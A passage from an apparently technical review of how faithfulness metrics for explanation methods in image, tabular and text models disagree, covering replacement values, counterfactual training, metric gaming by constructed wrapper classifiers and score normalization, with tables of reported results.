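MoRF scores for different methods tended to rise and fall together from image to image, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67, excluding the edge detector. For the single-pixel correlation metric, the range was 0.13 to 0.18. Tomsett and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of good reliability. It also suggests that much of a MoRF score depends on the image and the network, regardless of the attribution being scored.

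### Correlations that look like agreement

For the third question, they correlated the scores that two metrics gave the same maps across the images, separately for each explanation method. In this table, a negative correlation between MoRF and LeRF indicates agreement, because a high MoRF score is good and a high LeRF score is bad.

| Pair of metrics | Sign if they agree | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
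|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and MoRF | + | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel correlation and LeRF | − | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF and LeRF | − | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with average and with random color | + | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The correlation between MoRF and LeRF runs from 0.11 to 0.77, depending on the method. Tomsett and colleagues cite this spread as evidence that the two metrics don't measure the same thing. All of these correlations have the wrong sign, so they indicate weak to strong disagreement between the metrics. For SHAP, the images on which the explanation scores well on MoRF are mostly the images on which it scores badly on LeRF.

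A likely reason is that the network's confidence drops more easily on some images than on others. If a photograph is already barely recognizable, removing any 100 pixels lowers the output a lot, which raises both AOPC scores. On a photograph that the network classifies easily, both scores stay low. The positive correlation would then come far more from differences among the images than from differences among the explanations. The correlations in the first two rows have the right signs but are so weak that one score barely predicts the other.

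The last row compares one metric with itself under two replacement values. This pair should agree best, since both versions remove the same pixels in the same order, and it mostly does. But the correlation for deep Taylor decomposition is only 0.58, so the two versions can still rate individual images quite differently. The ranking of the methods also changed. SHAP had the best MoRF score with random colors, and gradient × input had the best score with the average color.

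Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, and they warn against treating their numbers as general facts about these metrics. They present the results as an illustration that such metrics *can* be unreliable, and recommend that researchers repeat the checks on their own models.

### Larger image benchmarks

Three years later, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* reported a much larger version of the same experiment. The researchers applied 14 explanation methods to eight image data sets, ranging from small greyscale images of handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs, and used 13 metrics to score the attributions for 256 correctly classified images from each set. Besides deletion, insertion and infidelity, the metrics included a version of deletion that removes whole segments of the image, the number of pixels that must be removed before the predicted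 class changes, and a test that pastes a misleading patch into the image and checks whether the attribution highlights it. One of the 13 measures how stable explanations are under small changes to the input, which is a separate property from faithfulness.

Most pairs of metrics correlated only weakly, and the pattern was similar across data sets. Alphas were also often low, and the highest were mostly on the two simplest data sets. No group of metrics was the most consistent everywhere.

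Some of that weakness is probably sampling noise, since a noisy metric correlates weakly even with another metric that measures the same property. One of the 13, Sensitivity-*n*, removes random sets of *n* pixels and correlates the change in output with their summed attribution scores, much as faithfulness correlation does. With 100 random sets drawn from the roughly 50,000 pixels of an ImageNet photograph, the result depends heavily on the draw. The researchers recomputed it 100 times for the same images and found that noise made up a large share of its variation. The score was much steadier when they removed random image segments, which are far fewer than pixels.

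The metrics in the benchmark also often agree. On the simplest data sets, most explanation methods beat a random attribution on nearly every metric. Deletion by pixels and deletion by segments also correlated more strongly on these data sets, as expected when a segment has only a few pixels. On ImageNet, most metrics' scores stayed fairly close to the originals when the replacement value changed from a constant to a blur or random noise. For MoRF deletion, the correlation was 0.87 between constant and blur and 0.85 between constant and noise. Insertion was less stable, with a correlation of 0.54 between constant and noise.

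MoRF and LeRF also agreed, which contradicts the findings of Tomsett and colleagues. This benchmark records the average output that remains after removal, so a low MoRF score and a high LeRF score are both good, and a negative correlation means agreement. The researchers found strong negative correlations and concluded that computing one of the two is usually enough. They removed at most 15% of the pixels, so here too the two orders covered different parts of the image. Tomsett and colleagues measured the probability of the predicted class, which can't rise above 1, while the later benchmark used the raw scores from before the conversion to probabilities, and these scores have no upper limit. The studies also used different networks, and neither isolates the cause of the conflicting results.

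The clearest conflicts were between methods that produce blurry attributions and methods that produce fine-grained ones. The blurry group includes Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer, and KernelSHAP, which here gives one score to each image segment. The fine-grained group includes DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients, which score individual pixels. On the medium and large images, each group beat the other on some metrics and lost on the rest. In a worked comparison on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the metrics used. DeepSHAP won by a wide margin on segment deletion and on the number of pixels that must be removed to change the class, so reporting only those two metrics would make DeepSHAP look like the better method.

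The pattern differed for two closely related methods, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. The metrics largely agreed on which was better, but the answer changed with the data set. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's attributions over several reference images and takes correspondingly more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images by most metrics. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images by almost every metric.

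*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, looked for metrics that duplicate one another. The study applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummy methods: a random map, an edge detector, and the same central blob for every image. It used two networks on 2,000 ImageNet images and one network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The researchers averaged each method's scores over the images and compared the metrics' rankings of the 12 methods using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Two metrics needed a tau above 0.9 to count as potentially redundant, so they could order at most three of the 66 pairs of methods differently.

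Two pairs of metrics met the standard, but neither pair measures faithfulness, which six of the 14 metrics do. The first pair, sparseness and complexity, measures how concentrated an attribution is on a few pixels. The tau between them was 0.97 and 1.0 for the two ImageNet networks and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. The second pair measures the average and the maximum change in an explanation when the input changes slightly, with taus of 0.91, 1.0 and 0.88 in the same order. Metrics that aim at one property can therefore rank a dozen methods almost identically, even across different networks. These are easy cases, though, since the average and the maximum come from the same perturbed images.

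The dummy methods serve mainly to test the metrics, because a sound faithfulness metric should rank all three below the real methods. Including them could also make the metrics look more similar than they are. Any two metrics that rank the random map last agree on at least 11 of the 66 pairs, however they rank the other methods.

### Classifiers for tabular data

Faithfulness metrics also disagree on tabular data, which lenders and insurers mostly use and in which each feature is a column such as income or age. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), six researchers at the bank Capital One, compared metrics on logistic regression models and small neural networks trained on each of five data sets, one synthetic and four public. The explanations came from DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, which all compare the input with reference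 data. The researchers tried four choices of reference data: the median of each column, a sample of the training data, five examples from the opposite class, and the five nearest neighbors. Pairing each method with each choice and adding a random attribution gave 13 candidate explanations, each computed three times.

The comparison used three metrics. Prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds small random changes to the top *k* features and measures how far the prediction moves. The ablation curve perturbs features in ranked order and tracks how well the model performs on the task. Bottleneck distance summarizes the shape of each candidate explanation's set of attributions and measures how far it is from the shapes of the other candidates, without perturbing any features. The candidate closest to the others scores best.

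Barr and colleagues report little consensus among the metrics with any of the three rank correlation coefficients they used. But the ablation curve and PGI ranked the same three candidates highest, in the same order, on all five data sets. Bottleneck distance was the outlier, as its top candidate never matched theirs.

| Data set | First choice, ablation curve and PGI | First choice, bottleneck distance |
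|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | DeepSHAP, opposite class | DeepSHAP, nearest neighbors |
| German credit | KernelSHAP, training data | DeepSHAP, opposite class |
| Adult (census income) | DeepSHAP, opposite class | DeepSHAP, median |
| Spambase (email) | Integrated Gradients, opposite class | DeepSHAP, median |
| Human activity recognition | Integrated Gradients, opposite class | KernelSHAP, opposite class |

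Across all three places, bottleneck distance shares only four of its 15 picks with the other two metrics. This is unsurprising, because it measures how similar an attribution is to the other candidates without testing it against the model's behavior. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the candidates are bad, the winner will probably be bad too.

The ablation curve and PGI ranked the lower-ranked candidates differently. A user who wants only the best explanation could ignore this disagreement, but it matters more to a researcher checking whether a new method beats an old one in the middle of the list. In a separate check, Barr and colleagues scrambled growing portions of an explanation known to be correct, and only the ablation curve worsened steadily.

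The apparent agreement at the top of the rankings also depends on PGI's settings. Barr and colleagues varied the number *k* of perturbed features on the Spambase data. Integrated Gradients scored best with opposite-class reference data up to *k* = 11, with the training sample from 12 to 41, and with column medians after that. At one fixed *k*, the random attribution scored better than the median-based one on PGI with small random changes.

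*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 data sets, using logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble. Feature ablation is a form of occlusion that replaces one column at a time with its average. The paper uses two faithfulness metrics, faithfulness estimate and selectivity. Faithfulness estimate correlates the attribution scores with the changes in the prediction when features are perturbed. Selectivity works like deletion, but with columns instead of pixels.

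They grouped the results by how well the models classified. In the band where the models' F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was between 70% and 75%, the average scores on examples that all three models got right were:

| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |

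Faithfulness estimate separates the methods sharply, while selectivity hardly distinguishes them. Feature ablation has the best score on both metrics in nine of the ten F1 bands. Kernel SHAP beats LIME on faithfulness estimate in every band, but LIME beats Kernel SHAP on selectivity in eight of them. The selectivity margins are at most 0.033, so these reversals are closer to a tie on selectivity and a clear win for Kernel SHAP on faithfulness estimate. Selectivity varies far more between bands, from about 0.3 to 0.6, than between methods.

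Feature ablation gets a near-perfect faithfulness estimate partly because, as Pereira and colleagues point out, the method and the metric use similar perturbations. Feature ablation computes almost the same numbers that the metric then checks it against. Yeh and colleagues proved a similar match between occlusion and infidelity. Ranking methods by faithfulness estimate therefore partly measures how closely they resemble feature ablation.

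### Written explanations from language models

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary sentences. These explanations have no importance scores, so researchers can't remove the top-ranked features and need other metrics. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared two such metrics in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning*. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama and Mistral-7B) answered questions from six data sets and wrote short step-by-step explanations.

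The first metric averages three tests that the model runs on its own explanation in fresh sessions.

1. The model writes questions based on the explanation, then judges whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them.
2. The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, then answers the original question with the rewritten text in front of it. The explanation passes if the answer changes.
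3. The model names five key words, and the researchers delete them. The model should now respond that it lacks the information to answer.

The second metric is a single test that closely resembles the second step above. The model makes the smallest edits to its explanation that would make it support a chosen alternative answer, and the explanation counts as faithful if a fresh session then gives that answer. Because this metric gives only a yes or no, Dhaini and colleagues converted the first metric to yes or no as well so they could compare the two. They counted an explanation as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its data set.

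On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the two metrics gave opposite results for 48.3% of the explanations, averaged over the four models. The rate was 36% for Mistral-7B and 54% for the larger Llama. Across all six data sets, the rate was 50.4%.

| Data set | Explanations | Opposite verdicts | Faithful on first metric only | Faithful on second metric only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
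| ECQA (everyday knowledge) | 310 | 48.3% | 104 | 46 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 168 | 45.8% | 48 | 29 |
| SNARKS (spotting sarcasm) | 181 | 50.7% | 42 | 50 |
| Boolean expressions | 250 | 52.8% | 65 | 67 |
| Causal judgment | 190 | 53.4% | 32 | 70 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 250 | 51.7% | 119 | 10 |

Two unrelated yes-or-no labels would also disagree half the time if one of them was "faithful" for half the items. Agreement this low is surprising because the second metric nearly duplicates one of the first metric's three tests.

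Some of the disagreement, however, comes from the cutoff. A cut at the 75th percentile should label about a quarter of the explanations faithful. On GSM8K, 119 of 250 explanations (48%) passed only the first metric, and others may have passed both. Many explanations must have tied at the cutoff, and the rule counts all of them as faithful. When many more explanations pass one metric than the other, the verdicts must differ on at least the extra ones, however well the underlying rankings match. Correlating the first metric's original scores with the second metric's verdicts would avoid this problem.

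Dhaini and colleagues say that within each data set, the metrics disagree in the same direction for every model. Their counts support this for ECQA, e-SNLI and GSM8K, but in each of the other three data sets, the direction is reversed for at least one model. On SNARKS, 16 of the smaller Llama's explanations pass only the first metric and 83 pass only the second. For Mistral-7B, 83 pass only the first and 5 pass only the second.

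The choice of metric also affected how well the explanations worked as examples in prompts. The researchers selected six questions with their explanations, put them into prompts as worked examples, and measured the models' accuracy on the remaining questions. On average, choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by only about 0.01 over random selection with either metric, but individual cases varied widely. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by 0.057 when the examples were selected using the first metric and by 0.405 when they were selected using the second. On ECQA, using the *least* faithful explanations according to the first metric lowered average accuracy by 0.155, mostly because one model's accuracy collapsed. Using the least faithful according to the second metric raised average accuracy by 0.046, more than using the explanations that metric rated most faithful.

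## Experiments on how features are removed and how scores are scaled

A single metric can also rank the same explanations differently depending on what the researcher puts in place of a removed feature. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, changing the replacement color changed which method had the best MoRF score. Researchers have since varied such settings to find out why they matter and whether a better choice would make the rankings agree.

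### Inputs unlike the training data

Blanking half the pixels in a photograph makes it an out-of-distribution input, so a classifier may lose confidence in it whether or not the missing pixels mattered. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows photographs with randomly chosen pixels blanked, blurred or averaged. Two standard image classifiers changed their predictions even though most of the content was still visible. A map that scatters its top scores across the image could therefore get a good deletion score even if it doesn't identify important pixels.

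Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual complaint about masked inputs is too weak. That complaint is that nobody can tell whether confidence fell because information was lost or because the input was strange. For one trained model there is no ambiguity, since replacing the features changed that model's confidence. Their objection is about what determines the model's response to the replaced features.

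Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its outputs by replacing the word with a placeholder token. Every score depends on the model's output when it sees only the placeholder. Because the placeholder never appeared in the training data, that output depends mostly on the model's starting weights and training settings. In an invented example, one random seed leaves the model 50% confident on the placeholder and another leaves it 80% confident. A word that gets 95% from both models then has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 in one and 0.15 in the other. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but these scores partly reflect the seed.

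To measure how strange different replacements are, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of it, on two data sets. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, in five ways:

- blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens
- substituting the placeholder token
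- deleting the tokens and closing the gap
- setting the tokens' internal representations to zero
- averaging the model's predictions over words that a language model proposes for the gaps

All five methods removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. Attention blocking and the placeholder did best. Using zeros was up to 10.45 points less accurate than using the placeholder for BERT on SST-2. Averaging over proposed words was regularly more than ten points below the best option, though it sounds the most natural of the five.

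### A classifier that recognizes masked text

Hsia and colleagues tested how much a score can vary when only a classifier's response to masked text changes. They trained a detector to tell whether an input is a complete text, the explanation alone, or the text without the explanation. In the last two cases, the detector also identifies which label the explanation was for. They then wrapped an existing classifier in the following rule.

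1. If the input is a complete text, return the original classifier's output.
2. If it is the explanation alone, return a confidence of 1 in the label that the explanation was for.
3. If it is the text without the explanation, return a confidence of 0 in that label.

On film reviews, the wrapped classifier matched the original's F1 score of 92.4, and the explanations of complete reviews stayed the same. On some other data sets, the detector's mistakes lowered F1 by up to 1.5 points. Each method's explanation was its top 10% of words. Sufficiency is sign-flipped below, so higher is better on both metrics.

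| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

Comprehensiveness rose far more than sufficiency because it had more room to rise. With the explanation removed, the original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average, and the wrapper cut that to 1.6%. With only the explanation as input, the original classifier was already 85.8% confident.

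Words chosen at random, without consulting the classifier, scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME scored 0.38 without it. The three real methods ranked in the order LIME, Integrated Gradients, attention without the wrapper, and in the reverse order with it.

The wrapped classifier is a different model from the original, and its confidence does collapse when the explanation is missing, but this makes the high scores harder to defend. The wrapper first checks every review for tampering, and none of the explanations mention that step. If anything, the same highlighted words describe the wrapped classifier less accurately than they describe the original. Their scores rose because comprehensiveness is computed from inputs that the classifier never receives in normal use. Since the explanations did not change, the result is evidence about the metric. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces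 classifiers like this one, only that a good score can't rule one out.

### Forty ways to hide part of an image

In images, the replacement value is one of several settings that interact. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combined five replacements, four patch sizes (25 to 5,000 patches per image) and two versions of the same classifier. The five replacements were:

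- the data set's average color
- the matching patch of a random training image
- a color drawn from the image itself
- a classical algorithm that fills gaps from the surrounding pixels
- a diffusion model, which paints a realistic patch

They scored six attribution methods and a random one on 100 ImageNet photographs in each of the 40 setups. MoRF produced 17 different rankings of the methods and LeRF produced 23. Among three of the methods, two replacements were enough to move Integrated Gradients from first place to last. Of the methods in the table, LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and saliency uses the size of the gradient.

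| Order of removal | Patches from other training images | Patches from a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| LeRF | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |

Blücher and colleagues summarized each setup with one number by removing patches in random order and averaging the classifier's confidence in its original prediction over the course of the removal. A high score means that the classifier can still use what remains of the image. What replaced the removed patches affected this random-removal score the most, about two and a half times as much as the number of patches did, and the patches' shape affected it the least. Diffusion gave the highest scores. Patches from other photographs gave low scores, probably because the classifier received evidence for two different things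 at once.

Human judgment is a poor guide to whether a blank patch is unusual for a model, because that can vary between models. The two classifiers had the same architecture, but the one trained on heavily altered images stayed confident in the right class even when average-colored patches covered much of the photograph.

The random-removal score, $r$, also explains much of the conflict between MoRF and LeRF. The area under the confidence curve lies between 0 and 1, and a random order gets about $r$ whichever end it starts from. The best possible MoRF area is 0, so a good attribution can beat the random one by at most $r$. The best possible LeRF area is 1, so there it can win by at most $1-r$. With a harsh replacement and $r=0.2$, the possible margin between good and random attributions is therefore much smaller for MoRF than for LeRF, and a gentle replacement reverses this. In the experiment,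 MoRF rankings were fully consistent at high $r$, and LeRF rankings were most consistent at medium $r$. When $r$ was low, the random attribution regularly beat established methods on both metrics.

Blücher and colleagues' remedy is to subtract one area from the other, which they call the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\text{SRG}=\text{LeRF area}-\text{MoRF area}.$$

If a harsher replacement lowers both the MoRF and LeRF curves by 0.15, the difference between them stays the same. When methods were ranked by this difference, the 40 setups gave 7 distinct rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighboring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the setups was 0.0005 for the difference, compared with 0.0110 for MoRF and 0.0128 for LeRF.

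This fix removes most of the disagreement between replacement values, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between the two orders of removal, because it combines them with equal weight. At any rationale length, the model's confidence is $f(x_R)$ when only the top features are kept and $f(x_{\setminus R})$ when they are removed. The first minus the second equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and SRG averages this difference over all lengths. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model, insertion minus deletion is 1.5 for attribution A and 1 for each of the others, so A ranks first. Someone who cares only about insertion would not learn from this score that A came last on insertion.

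The same thing happens in practice. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) introduces an attribution method called BiCAM and scores it by the same difference of areas, setting removed patches to zero. On ImageNet, BiCAM has a higher combined score than the next-best method (0.382 to 0.369). It does better on LeRF (0.548 to 0.530) but very slightly worse on MoRF (0.165 to 0.161, where lower is better).

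SRG also leaves an advantage for explanation methods that use the same replacement as the metric. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with several replacements, then scored each version using several replacements in the metric. In the SRG comparison, the matching version came first for three of the metric's four replacements and a close second for the fourth. When the metric filled removed regions from surrounding pixels, the matching version beat the others by 0.048 to 0.070. The margin is modest, since even the worst version scored 0.40, while LRP, the next best method, scored 0.35.

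### Newer ways to remove features

A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches, so researchers can remove a patch by blocking attention to it, much as Hase and colleagues did with words. This avoids adding artificial pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared this method with three fixed replacements in a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better, for a random map and four of the attribution methods. "Darkest value" means the lowest intensity in that scan.

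| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scores about the same as the random map, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse. With attention blocked, all four are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend strongly on the replacement. I read their numbers more cautiously, because the same two methods lead in every column and the gaps between them are well inside the confidence intervals. The replacement mostly changes whether the metric can separate a real explanation from a random one. The test set was also small (116 scans), and the classifier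 was right only 57% of the time.

Blocking attention avoids the choice of a replacement color, but the results still depend on how much is removed. Over the whole deletion curve, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tie at 0.336. Over the first 30% of the patches, Gradient Attention Rollout leads with 0.110 to Grad-CAM's 0.117, and on insertion Grad-CAM leads with 0.637 to 0.621. Those gaps are also within the intervals.

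Cohen and colleagues take a different route and paint a plausible alternative into the removed region. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Find the classifier's second most likely class for the image.
2. Cover the 10% to 50% of the image that the explanation ranks highest.
3. Have Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fill the gap, using the name of the second class as the prompt.
4. Count a success only if the classifier now predicts that second class, and weight the success by how well the explanation of the new image matches the repainted area or areas already linked to the second class.

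SmoothGrad ranked first for the convolutional networks when features were removed by blanking, blurring or averaging. It averages gradients over noisy copies of the input and tends to produce scattered maps. The new metric ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad first instead. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad ranked first under the other methods because they produced strange inputs. They show examples where blanking SmoothGrad's top pixels changed the prediction, but repainting them did not produce the expected class.

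That explanation is plausible, but the new metric may also be biased. Stable Diffusion struggles to repaint isolated pixels, so Cohen and colleagues first average each map into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which probably hurts a scattered map more than a compact one. A prediction can also change because the generator added convincing evidence for the second class, even if the covered region mattered little to the first. They limit repainting to half of the image partly because beyond that the generator often adds another object. They report that their rankings match human preferences better than the older rankings do. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, that is evidence of plausibility, so it can't show which ranking is faithful.

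Neither paper makes the older metrics agree. Other researchers compute several versions and report them together. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages every score over black, mean-colored and blurred replacements, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates with two kinds of perturbation because the choice affects the scores. An average is less sensitive to one odd replacement, but the method with the best average may still score worse than another method on one of the replacements.

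### Training models on masked inputs

If masked inputs cause trouble because the model has never seen any, researchers can include some in training. In what Hase and colleagues call counterfactual training, each training example is joined by a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.7 points on average across six data sets, while accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacement methods almost disappeared, though attention blocking still beat replacement with zeros by 2.23 points when 80% of the tokens were removed.

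The training also changed which explanation methods scored well. The table shows sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points, where lower is better, for five of the eight methods that Hase and colleagues tested. Anchors searches for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction, and the two search methods use gradients to search for good rationales.

| Method | Standard training | Counterfactual training |
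|---|---|---|
| Taylor search | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Gradient search | 17.6 | 34.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

LIME moved from fourth to first among these five, although its lead over Taylor search is within the margin of error. A search method that Hase and colleagues introduced was best in both columns, so the ranking changed more in the middle than at the top. Four of the five scores got worse, which Hase and colleagues attribute to the strange inputs in the standard case. It is easier to find a few words that push the confidence to 0 or 1 when the model has never learned to respond to masked text.

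Counterfactual training therefore removes most of the disagreement between replacement values, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency still rank methods differently. Gradient search and Taylor search each look for a separate rationale for each metric. On four of the five data sets in the main results, gradient search beat Taylor search on sufficiency and lost to it on comprehensiveness, before and after counterfactual training. Counterfactual training also produces a new model, so it can't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

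Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, add that random masking leaves open which features to mask during training, and how many. They instead train a model to output a rationale along with each prediction. During training, a second pass keeps the rationale and replaces all other features, and a penalty applies if the prediction changes. The designer still has to choose the replacement values. Bassan and colleagues offer a fixed value, random draws from a distribution, or the most damaging small changes that an attack can find. These options correspond to three definitions of sufficiency, and a rationale that meets one can fail another.

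Fine-tuning a copy of the model takes less computation. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the copy on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share such as 10%. To score an explanation, they remove randomly chosen parts of the highlighted region without exceeding that share, so the copy only receives inputs like those it was trained on. They tested the metric by degrading an explanation method in steps with increasing random error. This test is stricter than most because the correct ranking was known in advance. Their metric recovered that ranking better than earlier ones did on images, text and time series. An older metric sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

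This is good evidence that F-Fidelity penalizes added noise. It is weaker evidence about comparisons between methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM, which make different kinds of mistakes. The score also describes the copy of the model, which may rely on different features from the original. And F-Fidelity keeps separate scores for removing the explanation and for removing the rest, which can still conflict.

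A separately trained evaluator can also be gamed. EVAL-X, which Hsia and colleagues also tested, trains a new classifier on randomly masked texts and their true labels, then checks how accurately it predicts the label from the explanation alone. Hsia and colleagues gamed it by getting the original model's prediction and picking the ten words in the review most typical of that label, without examining how the model used any of them. The evaluator's accuracy on these fake explanations was 83.7%, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews, and it rose to 92.4% when the explanations had 100 words.

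Retraining the classifier from scratch after removing the top-ranked features also avoids unfamiliar inputs, but MoRF and LeRF still rank the methods inconsistently, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). In 2023, researchers tried to raise Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how consistently a metric ranks the methods across images, by changing how they trained image classifiers. They trained on adversarial images and on the altered images that the metrics produce, and they used a loss function that gives better-calibrated confidence. Better calibration should reduce the extreme confidence that distorted some of Tomsett and colleagues' scores. But two metrics could each reach an alpha of 1 and still rank the methods in opposite orders.

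### Models that use more features get lower scores

Even without strange inputs, a score can depend on the model as much as on the explanation. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that take four features, all equal to 1 in the example:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4.$$

Both models output 1. Because they are linear, the correct attributions are simply the weights. Comprehensiveness here is the average drop in output as the features go one at a time, largest first. For $f_1$ the total drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and for $f_2$ they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so

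$$\frac{0.4+0.7+0.9+1.0}{4}=0.75,\qquad \frac{0.7+0.9+1.0+1.0}{4}=0.90.$$

Both attributions are perfect, but the one for $f_2$ scores 0.15 higher because $f_2$ relies mainly on a single feature. Sufficiency, which removes the features with the smallest attributions first, also favors $f_2$, with a score of 0.35 against 0.50 (lower is better). OR and AND interactions also change the range of possible scores.

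The range of possible scores also varies among trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest comprehensiveness that any ordering of the words could reach averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering could get for that model and input:

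$$\text{normalized AOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit}-\text{lower limit}}.$$

This follows the paper's pseudocode. The paper's equation instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give perfect comprehensiveness a score of 0 and the worst possible comprehensiveness a score of −1.

The limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for $f_1$, and 0.35 and 0.90 for $f_2$. Suppose an explanation method swaps the two most important features in each model.

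| Model | Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | correct | 0.750 | 1.00 |
| $f_2$ | correct | 0.900 | 1.00 |
| $f_1$ | top two swapped | 0.725 | 0.90 |
| $f_2$ | top two swapped | 0.775 | 0.77 |

The faulty explanation of $f_2$ has a higher raw score than even the correct explanation of $f_1$. After normalization it has the lowest score in the table, which makes sense because the swap confused weights that differ more in $f_2$ (0.7 and 0.2) than in $f_1$ (0.4 and 0.3).

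Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering, which is practical only for very short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with beam search, which extends only the most promising orderings, one word at a time. Keeping five orderings was enough on most data sets, but news articles needed 1,000. With five, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

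One experiment compared raw and normalized scores for twelve language models and eight explanation methods. The table shows Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after normalization, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical.

| Data set | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
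|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across all the data sets, but normalizing sufficiency on SNLI did not change the ranking of models at all.

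Normalization was bound to leave the methods' rankings fairly stable. For a single model and input, it subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it can't change the order of the explanations. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank two explanations of one output in opposite orders, they therefore still do so after normalization. The methods' ranking can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs, because normalization gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range of scores.

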